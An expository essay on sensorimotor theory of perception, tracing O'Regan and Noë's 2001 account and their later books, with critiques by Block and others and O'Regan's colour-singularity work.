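# Sensorimotor theory in the later books of Alva Noë and Kevin O'Regan: perception, feel and machine experience

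## The 2001 theory and the questions it left open

Sensorimotor theory is an account of perception that treats seeing as a skilled way of exploring the surroundings with the eyes, the head and the rest of the body. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë set it out in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2001. O'Regan is an experimental psychologist who worked on eye movements in reading and came to wonder why the world looks steady when the eyes keep moving. Noë is a philosopher of perception. Each later developed the theory separately, Noë in *Action in Perception* (2004) and *Out of Our Heads* (2009), and O'Regan in *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell* (2011). The books start from the same theory but reach very different conclusions, above all on whether a machine could have experiences. Much of that disagreement goes back to questions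 the 2001 article left open.

### The inner picture

Many vision scientists assumed that the brain uses signals from the eyes to build a detailed internal representation of the scene, and that a person sees when this representation becomes active. The cortex contains maps whose layout follows that of the retina, and these look like good candidates for the representation.

O'Regan and Noë accepted that the maps exist and carry information, but they objected that an inner picture does not explain seeing. They imagined researchers finding a tiny projection room in a monkey's pineal gland, with a screen that showed exactly what the monkey was seeing. The researchers would be no closer to knowing how the monkey sees, because they still would not know how an image on that screen gives rise to sight.

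O'Regan and Noë argued that the brain does not need to correct the gaps and distortions in the image on the retina. Each jump of the eyes shifts and smears this image, and each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. If seeing depended on an inner picture, the brain would seem to need some way of realigning the picture, hiding the smear and filling the hole. O'Regan and Noë thought the brain could instead use the smear and the blind spot as information about what the eyes are doing. Similarly, when a person explores a face by hand and the nose falls between two fingers, it does not seem to have disappeared, and the gap between the fingers helps the person find out about the nose. They also argued that the brain has no need to store a copy of the scene, because the world serves as an "outside memory" that can be looked at again.

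### Seeing as exploration

O'Regan and Noë replaced the picture with what they called sensorimotor contingencies, or sensorimotor laws. *Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Pak, 2023) defines one as a quantifiable regularity between an action and its sensory consequences, and gives the example of a sponge's softness, which a person discovers by squeezing it. On the 2001 theory, seeing is exploring the surroundings while using a mastery of the laws typical of vision.

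A woman stands facing a radio that is playing on a shelf. If she moves her eyes upward from the front edge of the shelf, the image of the edge slides across her retina and bends, because the retina is curved. If she moves her eyes along the edge instead, hardly anything changes, since one stretch of a straight line is like the next. If she walks toward the radio, its image grows and the pattern of light on her retina flows outward. If she shuts her eyes, the image goes blank.

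The sound follows different rules. It stays the same when she moves her eyes or closes them, but turning her head changes the tiny delay between its arrival at one ear and at the other. Walking toward the radio makes the sound louder but hardly changes its pitch.

The woman could not write these laws down and does not need to, because her knowledge of them is practical, like knowing how to tie a shoelace. Such knowledge becomes noticeable mostly when something disrupts it. People who put on glasses with a new prescription see the world distort for a while as they move their heads, because the image now shifts by unfamiliar amounts.

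These differences between the laws are supposed to explain why seeing is unlike hearing. An older answer came from the physiologist Johannes Müller, who held in 1838 that each sense has its own "specific nerve energy". The modern version is that an experience is visual because the signals travel from the retina to the visual cortex. O'Regan and Noë asked what about those pathways makes the experience visual, and found no answer. They argued that seeing differs from hearing in the same way that riding a horse differs from riding a motorcycle. The two rides feel different because the rider does different things, and nobody looks for a special horse-riding essence to explain it. Reviewers of the manuscript suggested that Müller's idea might be rescued if the brain performs different calculations in different pathways. O'Regan and Noë replied that this comes close to the sensorimotor view, but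 that different calculations are not enough, because the relation between movement and input has to follow different laws too.

To be visually aware of something, a person must also use her mastery of the laws in thinking, planning or talking, which she can do to a greater or lesser degree. A driver deep in conversation steers and brakes in response to the car ahead without noticing that it is red. O'Regan and Noë compared her, as far as the redness goes, to an automatic pilot. They gave this condition little space in 2001, but it matters a good deal in O'Regan's later work.

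### Two findings that spoke for the theory

People often fail to notice when a large part of a scene changes, which psychologists call change blindness. If they carried a detailed picture of the scene in their heads, they ought to notice. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, tested change blindness with 48 colour photographs of real scenes, each paired with an altered version in which one object or area had moved, changed colour or disappeared. The two versions alternated on a screen, each appearing twice before the other replaced it. Each image lasted 240 milliseconds and was followed by a grey blank of 80 milliseconds. Ten observers, who knew what kinds of change to expect, pressed a key when they saw the change and then described it.

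Five other people had described the photographs beforehand. Observers needed 10.9 seconds on average to find a change to something none of the five had mentioned, and more than 50 seconds for some pictures. They needed 4.7 seconds to find a change to something at least three had mentioned. Without the blanks, they found the changes in 0.9 seconds.

Rensink and colleagues also ruled out some mundane explanations. Showing each version for longer barely helped, so observers had already had enough time to take in the image. Naming the relevant part of the scene in advance made the search much faster, so the changes were not hard to see. Normally a sudden change produces a flicker of motion that draws attention to it. The blanks mask that signal, so observers have to search the picture piece by piece.

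These results are strong evidence against the idea that people build up a lasting, detailed internal picture and check the world against it. They do not show that people have no detailed picture at any given moment. Rensink and colleagues themselves proposed that the next image overwrites whatever attention has not picked out, which would allow for a detailed picture that lasts very briefly. O'Regan and Noë knew of this possibility but thought it fitted badly with experiments in which small "mudsplashes" appear on the image at the moment of the change. People miss the change even though the splashes do not cover it. Even so, a person could hold two pictures in succession and fail to compare them. None of these results shows that seeing *consists in* the mastery of sensorimotor laws. O'Regan and Noë acknowledged this. They offered the theory as a general framework and did not present the experiments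 as tests of it in the ordinary sense.

Sensory substitution bears more directly on the theory's central claim. If the laws, not the nerves, make an experience visual, something like sight should be possible through another sense if its input obeys roughly the right laws. White, Saunders and colleagues reported such a case in 1970 in *Seeing with the skin*. They connected a television camera to 400 small vibrators, set in a 20-by-20 square in the back of a dental chair. Each vibrator buzzed when its part of the camera's view was bright, so the people in the chair, some blind from birth and others sighted but blindfolded, received a coarse moving image on their backs.

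One task was to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With the camera fixed and nobody correcting their mistakes, people were still close to chance after 60 trials. With correction, they reached 60 per cent after 54 trials. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they made no errors in the last 18 of 54 trials and answered within about a second. They also spoke of objects in front of them when they moved the camera themselves, rather than the feelings on their backs they had reported with a fixed camera. Some ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image.

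O'Regan and Noë took this as direct support for the central idea of their theory, and wrote that users could identify objects only once they controlled the camera. This claim is a little too strong. White and colleagues had at first believed much the same, but then found that experienced blind users could judge whether stripes were vertical or horizontal, quickly and almost without error, while hardly moving the camera. For harder judgements, such as which edge of a tilted board was nearer, the same users all scanned. Movement clearly helped people to learn, and some tasks continued to require it, but people who had already learned could do others without it.

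The result was also not quite sight. The device conveyed no colour and very little detail, and blind users who had mastered it were disappointed to find that pictures of people they loved stirred no feeling in them. O'Regan and Noë still called it seeing, because they held that seeing comes in degrees.

### The problem of experience

Even if the theory is right about how people find their way around by sight, it leaves open why any of this should feel like something. The philosopher David Chalmers named this the hard problem, the problem of why experience accompanies physical processes at all. A related term, the explanatory gap, comes from the philosopher Joseph Levine and refers to the missing link between a description of what happens in the brain and a description of how an experience feels. In *Contemporary Sensorimotor Theory*, an introduction to later work in the field, Bishop and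 Martin follow O'Regan and Noë in dividing the gap into separate puzzles, of which only the last is the hard problem: why a thing looks round and not square, why one experience is visual and another tactile, and why there is any experience in the first place.

The philosopher Ned Block drew a further distinction that recurs throughout the debate. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, for guiding action and for report. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block thought a state could be conscious in one sense without being conscious in the other. In one example, people deep in conversation suddenly notice a drill that has been roaring outside. On Block's description they had been hearing it all along, so they had the experience before they had access to it. O'Regan and Noë denied this. They said that the people's ears and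 brains had registered the drill, but that people do not hear a sound until they can make use of it.

O'Regan and Noë were equally critical of the opposite case, which Block called superblindsight. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well above chance what is there. Block imagined a patient whose guesses were so good and came so readily that he could speak and act on them as a sighted person would, while still having no visual experience of that region. O'Regan and Noë replied that if someone can describe a painting in full, and loses track of it when the lights go out, it is hard to know what it would mean to say that he does not experience it. This is a fair challenge, but it will not persuade readers who find the case easy to imagine.

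Their own account of how things feel relies on an analogy with driving a Porsche. The feeling of driving one consists of the way the car leaps forward when the driver presses the pedal and the way it takes a corner, together with the driver's confident grasp of all this, rather than a single inner sensation. They argued that seeing red is similar. The centre of the retina samples colour differently from its edges, so the input changes in a characteristic way as the eyes move on and off a red patch. To experience the red is to explore the patch with a practical grasp of these changes. Brain science still has to explain how the brain makes these skills possible, but on their view there is no further, unitary quality of redness to explain, and they concluded in the article that there is no explanatory gap.

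### What remained open

The first difficulty is the role of movement. In the article, O'Regan and Noë made exploring the environment a condition of vision and treated seeing without eye movements as an exception. Critics objected that paralysed people can see and that dreamers have experiences while lying still. In their reply, O'Regan and Noë wrote that action is not necessary for experience after all, but that knowledge of how movement would affect the input is. A paralysed person can have that knowledge if she once had some control over what she saw.

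This answer is sensible, but it creates a difficulty for the theory. O'Regan and Noë also conceded that the brain is in some sense the seat of this knowledge, and that brain activity is enough to produce the experiences of a dream. In the 2001 article, they had maintained that no state of the brain is sufficient for experience. If a sleeping brain can produce experience on its own, a defender of the theory has to explain what the body and the world contribute to waking sight beyond training and input.

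The article and the reply also differ on why experience feels like anything. In the article, O'Regan and Noë dismissed the question as the product of a mistaken idea of experience, but in the reply they claimed to have answered it. They compared seeing a book on the table with knowing that there is a book in the next room. If a person blinks or leans over, the input from the book on the table changes, and if that book suddenly moves, it seizes her attention. Neither is true of the book next door. They called the first feature bodiliness and the second grabbiness, and argued that the two explain why seeing has the forceful presence that mere thought lacks.

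Perhaps they do, but the comparison is between two states of a person who is already conscious, and it is not obvious how it could explain why she is conscious at all. Several commentators pressed this point. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey was among the friendlier critics, since his own theory also treats sensations as actions, but in *Doing it my way* (2001) he complained that some of the proposals about how we use our eyes would do little to explain the character of conscious experience in general.

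The 2001 theory also left open what sort of thing can have experiences. In a footnote, O'Regan and Noë allowed that machines are aware to exactly the extent that they can plan and behave rationally. They went further in the reply, writing that there would be "something it is like" for a suitably built robot to perceive. Whether a machine could perceive in this sense depends on what it takes to *know* a sensorimotor law, a notion they said they were taking as primitive. They had credited even a missile's guidance system with a kind of mastery, but denied that a laptop programmed with the laws would know them in the relevant sense. According to Bishop and Martin, Noë and O'Regan came to disagree on this point, with Noë holding that consciousness needs life to get started and O'Regan that it needs the right kind of cognitive access, which a robot might one day have.

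## Noë on perception as bodily skill and on where consciousness is found

The 2001 article left it unclear how a person's knowledge of sensorimotor laws relates to her experience. In *Action in Perception*, Noë answered with his constitutive claim that perceiving consists partly in a practical grasp of how sensation changes with movement. He also argued that touch, not sight, should be the model for all perception. He called this view the enactive approach, borrowing the term from Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson but using it in a somewhat different sense.

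Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, a lightly amended version of the book's first chapter, compared seeing to the way a blind person perceives a cluttered room by tapping her way across it. She finds out about the room bit by bit, and the tapping is how she perceives it. If seeing is like this, a creature with no bodily skills at all could not see. Noë thought that most people instead model seeing on photography. A photographer may carry a camera up a hill to get a view, but the climb is not part of the photograph. Likewise, people suppose that moving puts the eyes in a good spot and that seeing then happens inside the head. The philosopher Susan Hurley called this the input-output picture.

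### The back of the tomato

A person looking at a tomato sees only the side that faces her, yet it looks to her like a whole tomato. Noë calls this perceptual presence, and in another *Précis of Action In Perception* he described it as a sense of the visual presence of the back. He explained it by the perceiver's access to what she cannot currently see. She knows, without thinking about it, that leaning over or turning the tomato would bring the back into view. The same idea explains why a room seems richly detailed to someone who takes in very little of it at any moment.

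Noë treated shape in a similar way. In a passage that Briscoe (2008) quotes, he says that a round plate seen from an angle has an elliptical look, and that to see it as round is to understand how that look would change as one moved.

Pace (2005), in a review of *Action in Perception*, found a difficulty in this. An Ames room is a crooked room that looks rectangular from one spot. Noë wrote in one place that it does not really look rectangular, because moving would reveal its true shape. Elsewhere he wrote, more plausibly, that the viewer is under an illusion because she draws on the wrong expectations. On the second account, her experience depends on what she expects to happen if she moves, not on what would actually happen. Expectations seem to be internal to the perceiver. If they explain perceptual presence, it gives little support to Noë's further view that experience extends beyond the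 head.

### Experiential blindness

If skill is part of seeing, someone with working eyes but no grasp of the sensorimotor laws should fail to see. Noë called this condition experiential blindness, and he looked for real cases of it.

Noë began with people who had been blinded by cataracts early in life and later had surgery. On the input-output picture, removing a cataract should be like opening a blind. Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace described a patient, S.B., who heard a voice when the bandages came off, turned towards it and saw a blur. He worked out that it must be a face because he knew voices come from faces. Oliver Sacks's patient Virgil also saw only a meaningless mixture of light, movement and colour until the surgeon spoke. A month after his operation, S.B. could pass at first for a normally sighted man, but when he sat down he did not look round the room. Noë concluded that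 such patients have visual sensations they do not understand, as a listener may hear a foreign language without understanding it.

The obvious objection is that these patients' sensations may be abnormal. Virgil reported a blur, and years of disuse can stunt the connections that mature vision needs. Noë conceded that the objection has some force, and that these cases cannot settle the matter unless someone rules it out. Later evidence makes the cases look weaker still. In *The Newly Sighted Fail to Match Seen with Felt* (2011), Richard Held and colleagues tested five young people in India soon after surgery. They did poorly at picking out by sight a shape they had just felt, but they were good at matching one seen shape to another, so they could already see something of shape.

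Noë therefore put more weight on distorting goggles, whose wearers have normal eyes and a normal visual history. Lenses that swap left and right send light from an object on the left to the part of the retina that usually receives light from the right. Noë argued that the wearer at first partly fails to see, rather than simply seeing the object on the right. His main example was K, a subject in Ivo Kohler's experiments who wore prism spectacles. When K moved his head, walls seemed to slant, trucks to bend and the road to arch like a wave. Noë held that the light reaching K's eyes was sharp and full of information, but that K had lost his grasp of how the input changes with movement.

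On Noë's reading of Kohler, people then adapt to reversing goggles in stages. First, things on the left look as if they are on the right, although the wearer's left hand still feels as if it is on the left. Next, vision overrides the other senses, so that the hand also feels as if it is on the right, and a snap of its fingers sounds as if it comes from the right. Finally, if the wearer moves about and explores, things on the left look as if they are on the left again, even though they still stimulate the parts of the retina and brain that things on the right stimulated before the goggles went on. When K took his spectacles off, the chaos came back, although his eyes were now receiving the same kind of stimulation as before the experiment.

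This last observation is the best evidence Noë has. The stimulation is familiar but the experience is not, and the difference seems to lie in what the wearer has learned. But "blindness" is a strange word for it, because K recognised the trucks and houses, and he was still seeing a truck when it appeared to bend. Noë granted that the blindness was only partial. Prisms also curve straight lines and squeeze parts of the image, so some of the distortion K reported may have come from the stimulation itself.

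The final stage of adaptation is in doubt too. In *The Myth of Upright Vision* (1999), David Linden and colleagues studied four people who wore inverting spectacles for six to ten days. The wearers quickly learned to act skilfully but did not report that the world had come to look upright, which is awkward for Noë because their skill recovered without a matching change in how things looked. He could answer that they needed longer or had not mastered all the relevant laws, but he would then need a way to check this that does not rely on how things looked to them.

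Another line of evidence concerns learning. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed two kittens to a carousel. One walked in a circle, and its walking carried the other through the air around the same circle. Both received the same visual stimulation, but only the kitten that walked developed normal depth perception and coordination of eye and paw. Noë took this to show that an animal has to move itself to learn the sensorimotor laws. In a note he called the example somewhat misleading, because the passive kitten was not blind and could still learn from moving its eyes and head. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, cites a finding by Mark Wexler that is harder to explain by abnormal development. People judge depth and shape differently when their own movement changes what they see than when something else moves them in the same way.

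### Perceivers who cannot act

People with optic ataxia can describe an object's position and tilt fairly well but cannot reach for it accurately, so they seem to see without bodily skill. Noë replied that a perceiver must understand how moving would change her sensations, and a patient who misses the object may still understand that. He said he had never claimed that seeing is *for* guiding action.

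Noë kept to the 2001 reply about paralysis, that paralysed people still have their sensorimotor knowledge. He added that they can usually move their eyes and head, and that paralysis of the eyes would probably cause blindness, since an image held still on the retina fades. But he also compared this fading to the way people stop feeling their clothes against their skin. If the image fades for the same reason, the receptors need changing input, but the change need not come from the perceiver's own skill.

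Noë then imagined someone who could not act at all. He started from a real man, Ian Waterman, who lost all sense of the position of his body below the neck after a viral illness. Waterman learned to move again by watching his limbs, and he collapses if the lights go out. Noë's imaginary person has lost the same sense and is also deaf and blind, but she still has feeling in her skin. Someone presses a warm spoon against her thigh. Noë thought she might feel warmth without feeling it *on her thigh*, and that she would certainly not perceive a warm object in the world. She also could not feel that a box was rectangular, because she could not run her hands along its edges.

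The box example is convincing, but the spoon example is less so. The spoon example is also in tension with Noë's reply about paralysis. If paralysed people keep their sensorimotor knowledge, someone who became inert last week should have kept hers too, and on Noë's view she might perceive the spoon perfectly well. He needs a person who has *never* been able to act, and we have only intuitions about what such a person would perceive.

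### Ned Block's objection

Ned Block reviewed the book in 2005 and argued that Noë had confused what causes an experience with what constitutes it. Thompson and Cosmelli quote Block's question in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World* (2012): what is the minimum needed to guarantee that a particular experience occurs? Noë thinks this minimum includes the skilled, active body, while Block thinks it includes nothing outside the brain. On Block's view, moving about may train the brain and feed it signals, but the right brain state would bring the experience with it even if that state came about in some other way.

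In discussing the input-output picture, Noë gives the example of a boxer who needs training to throw a good left hook, though how hard the punch lands does not depend on how he learned it. Block in effect thinks that seeing is like the punch. The evidence from the cataract patients, the goggles and the kittens is compatible with this, since it shows that movement and learning affect what people and animals see, which Block accepts. Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, went through seven lines of evidence in Noë's book and reached the same conclusion.

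Block also had examples in which skill and experience seem not to match. One was dreaming, which critics had already raised in 2001. In O'Regan and Block's *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (2012), he restated another example from his 2005 review. Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy asked people to pick up rectangular blocks placed 5 to 70 degrees from where they were looking, and measured the gap between finger and thumb as they reached. At 70 degrees, people's grip was about as accurate as at 5, but they were only about a tenth as good at consciously telling the blocks apart. Noë can reply, as he did about optic ataxia, that knowing how to grip a block is not the knowledge he had in mind. He then has to say which skills do count, without simply choosing the ones that match what people consciously see.

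Some of Noë's defenders think Block and Prinz rely on too crude a contrast between causes and constituents. Barandiaran (2012), in *Pushing the accelerator on enactive perception*, answered Prinz with a simulation meant to illustrate a richer kind of coordination. A simpler reply is to treat the constitutive claim as a claim about what perception is. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* attributes to Hurley a similar view, that perception and agency depend on each other because of what each essentially is, whatever the causal links between them. Thompson and Cosmelli also defend Noë this way, arguing that to perceive is to interact with the world. Just as no state of one person's brain could be a handshake, on their account no inner state could be an act of perceiving.

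This reply defends a claim about *perception*, but Block was talking about *experience*. Everyone agrees that a dreamer is not perceiving her surroundings, yet she still has experiences. To answer Block, Noë needed a claim about consciousness.

### Consciousness outside the head

In *Out of Our Heads*, Noë (2009) argued that consciousness takes brain, body and world working together. By consciousness he meant thinking, feeling and the fact that a world "shows up" for us. He rejected the view that Francis Crick called the astonishing hypothesis, on which a person's joys, memories and sense of self are nothing more than the behaviour of nerve cells. Noë did not find this very astonishing, because Descartes had already held that something inside each of us does the thinking, and Crick had only replaced Descartes's immaterial thing with the brain.

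Noë compared consciousness to money. Nothing in the paper of a dollar bill makes it worth a dollar, and when francs and marks ceased to be legal tender, the notes lost their value without changing physically. He suggested that a person's consciousness may likewise depend on her history and surroundings as well as on her brain. He also wrote that consciousness is more like dancing than digestion, because it is something a person does rather than something that goes on inside her.

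Noë introduced the comparison with money to describe a possibility. For the comparison to hold fully, a change in someone's surroundings would have to be able to change her experience while her brain stayed exactly the same. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Thompson and Cosmelli quote, denies that this can happen, and the example of banknotes gives no reason to think that it does.

Locked-in syndrome, in which a patient is conscious but almost completely paralysed, is a problem for the comparison with dancing. Noë describes Julia Tavalaro, who spent six years in a New York hospital where she was known as "the vegetable" before a loved one noticed that she was conscious. He uses such cases to show how hard it is for doctors to detect consciousness. Most of these patients can move their eyes and hear what goes on around them, so Noë can say that they still interact with the world enough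 for his thesis to hold. But he also mentions total locked-in syndrome, in which it is difficult to see what the patient is still *doing*, unless listening and thinking are enough.

### The brain in the vat

If Block is right, a brain in a vat could have experiences like anyone else's. Noë called the idea absurd, but he also gave an argument against it, which he credited to an essay in which Thompson and Cosmelli work through what an engineer would have to build.

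A brain kept alive outside a body needs a fluid to float in, a way to remove waste, and a supply of blood or a substitute that increases wherever its cells are busiest. How busy they are depends largely on the brain's own spontaneous activity, so the supply can't follow a fixed plan set from outside. The brain and the apparatus that sustains it have to regulate each other. For normal visual experience, the apparatus must also stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve and adjust the pattern to each eye movement the brain commands. Thompson and Cosmelli think the best and probably the only way to do this is to give the brain real sense organs that it can control. The apparatus is then a kind of body, so the brain is no longer disembodied.

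Nobody knows how much of the brain is needed for consciousness. Noë also argued that if scientists cannot say in advance which regions would be enough, they are not entitled to assume that the whole brain would be.

All this makes the vat much harder to imagine, but it does not show that the apparatus is part of what experience consists in. An aquarium pump does much of what a river does for a fish, but it is not part of the fish. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that if brain and body cannot be separated, scientists cannot explain consciousness by looking at the brain alone. They mean what they call creature consciousness, which is being conscious at all rather than having a particular experience, such as seeing red. It depends on deep brain structures that also help to regulate the body. Experiments that match brain activity to particular experiences cannot explain it, because the people in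 them are already conscious. This is a good point about method, but Thompson and Cosmelli also accept that experience could depend on brain states alone, in Block's sense, even if nobody could ever separate a brain from its body, so the vat argument does not refute Block.

Block had in any case described an example with no vat or engineer, in which particles come together by chance and form a free-standing brain in exactly the right state. He held that the experience would occur. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that bare neurons, without blood vessels and supporting cells, would not hold together for long enough. Even if they did, they argue, there would be no biological reason to think that such a brain would experience anything. They say that a stomach outside the body might go through all its usual motions, but it would not be digesting. This is an odd comparison to use on Noë's behalf, given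 what he says about digestion, and it assumes what Block denies, that experience needs a body and a world as digestion needs food. But Block's confidence that the accidental brain would have the experience is no better supported, since nobody has any evidence about such a brain.

### What becomes of the hard problem

Noë argued that neuroscientists have no plausible account of how the activity of cells produces the redness of red because they are looking for the place in the brain where consciousness happens, and there is no such place. If he is right, one version of the hard problem disappears, since nobody needs to explain how brain tissue by itself produces experience.

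But the original question was about *any* physical process, and bodies and surroundings are as physical as brains. Someone who can imagine a brain working without experience can also imagine a whole animal finding food and avoiding predators without it. Noë would probably say that nobody can seriously hold this doubt. He argued that our confidence in other minds is practical and comes from the life we share with other people, not from a theory about them. That may well explain why nobody really doubts that their friends are conscious, but it doesn't explain why those friends are conscious.

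Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch wrote in 1991 that enaction brings forth a world. Noë long resisted this, and held that we make experience and not the world. He softened his position in a 2021 paper that Thompson quotes, writing that acting makes the world in the sense that it changes the situations people find themselves in.

Thompson welcomes this and thinks that Noë's earlier work already pointed the same way. His example is the unchanging input as the eyes follow a straight line, a pattern that belongs to the eye and the line together. He adds that animals remake their surroundings by building nests and dams. The claim about the line is more contentious than the one about nests and dams, because the edge of a shelf seems to be straight whether or not anyone looks at it. Thompson answers that "world" here means the world as it shows up for living things, and that the world physicists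 describe is an abstraction from it. If that is correct, the hard problem wrongly starts from a physical world described as if nobody were in it. This claim is much larger than the one Noë set out to defend in 2004, and experiments with goggles and kittens cannot establish it.

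## O'Regan on why experience has a feel

Noë hoped to get rid of the hard problem by showing that consciousness does not happen in the brain alone. O'Regan instead broke experience down into parts. In *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell*, O'Regan (2011) set out to explain how people, unlike the robots of the day, can have the impression of consciously feeling a pain or the red of a sunset. He called the quality of such an experience its feel, and he gave a different answer to each of three questions: what gives a feel its particular quality, why it seems present in a way that thoughts do not, and what makes a person conscious of it.

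### Squeezing a sponge

O'Regan's favourite example, which he got from the philosopher Erik Myin, is the softness of a sponge. He held that the feel of softness consists in the sponge squishing when a person presses it. He saw no need to look for brain cells that generate softness or any other feel.

In his 2012 exchange with Block, O'Regan went through the example step by step. The brain activates the muscles, the fingers press, and the signals from the skin change. The brain detects that the relation between the pressing and the signals resembles one the person has learned to classify as softness. It also detects that the interaction involves touch and is happening now. The person has access to these categories but not to the laws relating the pressing to the signals. She knows that she is feeling something soft, but she could not say how the pressure on each fingertip changes as she squeezes.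 O'Regan used this to explain why feels are hard to put into words.

A sponge still feels soft at the end of a squeeze, when the fingers have stopped moving. O'Regan and Degenaar, in *What is the brain doing in the sensorimotor theory?*, compare the person squeezing it to a jeweller who exercises a skill even while keeping still to solder a ring. O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Sensory consciousness explained (better) in terms of 'corporality' and 'alerting capacity'*, make a similar point with a party game in which a player reaches into a bag and tries to identify a comb or a potato by touch. At first she feels edges and textures on her fingertips. Then she suddenly feels a whole object, although her fingers still touch only a few small parts of it. O'Regan, Myin and Noë thought the change came from her grasp of what she would feel if she moved her fingers.

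The game is good evidence that such knowledge affects what people feel, but the player felt the textures before she recognised the object, so the theory must explain that feeling too. It can explain roughness, which a person discovers by sliding a finger over a surface. A brief flash of light is harder to explain because it ends before anyone can explore it. O'Regan told Block that a flash looks convincingly visual because the input resembles what the retina receives from moment to moment in ordinary seeing. This is reasonable, but it gives the input itself a larger role than he suggests when he claims that laws *completely* determine the quality of an experience.

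### Why seeing feels more real than imagining

A woman looks at a red mug, then shuts her eyes and imagines it. The mug she sees has what O'Regan called sensory presence, and the imagined one has much less. He explained the difference with four properties, two of which he and Noë had used in 2001.

Those two are bodiliness and grabbiness. The real mug has bodiliness because the signals from it change as soon as the woman moves her eyes or head, whereas moving them does not affect the imagined mug. It has grabbiness because her eyes would jump to it if it toppled over. In an example from O'Regan and colleagues, a man looking at his grandmother would notice at once if her glasses disappeared, but if some small event in his brain erased his memory of them, he would not notice until he tried to recall them.

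Insubordinateness means that what happens in the world does not simply follow one's wishes. Someone can take the real mug away, whereas the imagined mug mostly stays where the woman puts it. Richness is the amount of detail available. The real mug has scratches and reflections she has never noticed, while the imagined mug has only the detail she gives it. Bishop and Martin note that O'Regan left richness out of his later accounts.

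O'Regan thought that these properties together plausibly amount to there being "something it's like" to have a sensory experience, and that the automatic processes of the nervous system lack them, which would explain why nobody feels those processes. Blood pressure is a useful test. Sensors in the arteries constantly signal it to the brain, but the signal has little richness, and an ordinary rise does not grab attention. However, blood pressure changes within seconds when a person stands up, which looks like bodiliness, and it rises and falls whether she likes it or not, which looks like insubordinateness. O'Regan could reply that far more movements affect sight, where the slightest twitch of an eye changes the input. Even so, the explanation seems to depend mostly on grabbiness and richness, and he later dropped richness.

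One attraction of the proposal is that scientists can measure these properties. O'Regan and colleagues suggested measuring bodiliness by how much the input changes when the body moves, and grabbiness by how strongly people turn towards a sudden change. An experience with a little of both should then have a little feel, such as driving a Porsche, the example from 2001, where most of the driver's movements don't affect the car. In the 2011 book, O'Regan plotted experiences such as hunger, itches and driving on a graph of bodiliness against grabbiness. He expected people to say that experiences high on both had a real sensory feel.

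Pain fits the graph less well. In *Why things feel the way they do*, O'Regan (2015) asks why pain hurts instead of merely provoking avoidance. A steady toothache changes little when the sufferer moves her eyes or hands, yet few experiences are more present. O'Regan can point to the toothache's extreme grabbiness, which explains why she cannot ignore it. But grabbiness does not explain why the toothache hurts, since a loud alarm is also hard to ignore without being painful.

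### The driver at the red light

In his 2011 book, O'Regan returned to the distracted driver of the 2001 article, who this time stops at a red light. O'Regan thought that ordinary usage allows us to say the driver experienced the red without being conscious of it. To be conscious of it, he argued, the driver needs two tiers of cognitive access. The driver must use the fact that the laws of red currently apply, which lets him stop, and must also have access to the fact that he is using it. The absent-minded driver has only the first kind of access.

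This departs from the 2001 article, in which O'Regan and Noë denied that people hear a drill before they can make use of the sound. It also separates consciousness from sensory presence, which most philosophers treat as one thing. O'Regan told Block that they are "two quite separate things", because presence depends on properties such as bodiliness and grabbiness, and consciousness depends on access. The light that the driver ignores has as much bodiliness as it would if he attended to it, so there seems to be something it is like to see the light even though he is not conscious of seeing it. This is very hard to accept if "something it's like" means, as it usually does, something it is like *for the driver*. O'Regan would do better to say that the four properties settle what an experience will be like *if* the person becomes conscious of it. But then the second tier of access would have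 to be what makes it like anything for him at all, and O'Regan offers little reason to think that it could.

### The laws of red

Softness suits the theory because squeezing is obviously an action, but seeing red does not seem to be one. Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, looked for the laws of colour in how surfaces change the light that falls on them.

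The eye has three types of cone, which respond most to long, medium and short wavelengths, so the cones reduce any light to three numbers. Let *u* be the three numbers a light produces when it shines straight into the eye, and *v* the three it produces after bouncing off a surface. Both change when the light changes, for example when someone carries a piece of red paper from the sun into the shade. Philipona and O'Regan found that for each surface a single 3×3 matrix *A* converts *u* into *v* (*v* = *Au*), with an error of at most about 1.5 per cent of the variance.

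The reason is that natural daylight is very nearly a mixture of three fixed spectra, in amounts that vary with the weather and the time of day. If *c* stands for the three amounts, the cones' response to the direct light is *u* = *Uc*, where the matrix *U* depends on the cones and the three spectra. Their response to the reflected light is *v* = *Vc*, where *V* also depends on the surface. Solving the first equation for *c* and substituting into the second gives *v* = *VU*⁻¹*u*, so *A* is *VU*⁻¹. On O'Regan's view, to see red is to engage with a surface whose reflected light changes as the matrix for red describes. O'Regan and Degenaar add that the brain only has to check that the changes fit the matrix, not predict each one.

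As daylight varies, the cone signals from most surfaces vary in three dimensions, but those from a *singular* surface stay close to a plane or a line. Philipona and O'Regan measured this with the eigenvalues of the surface's matrix. For most surfaces, there are three directions in the space of cone signals along which the surface only scales the signal, and the eigenvalues are the three scaling factors. If one is close to zero, the signals lie near a plane, and if two are, they lie near a line. The singularity index is the larger of two ratios, the largest eigenvalue to the middle one and the middle one to the smallest. A surface with eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.03 and 0.02 would score 20, and an even grey with three eigenvalues of 0.3 would score 1.

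They compared the index with the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrial societies picked the best example of each of their colour words from a set that included 320 highly saturated chips. The most popular choices were close to what English speakers call red, yellow, green and blue, and the index peaked at or near the same chips. The peaks also lay close to the unique hues, such as the red that looks neither yellowish nor bluish. The result was striking because vision scientists had found no good explanation for why these four hues should be special in the known mechanisms of colour vision.

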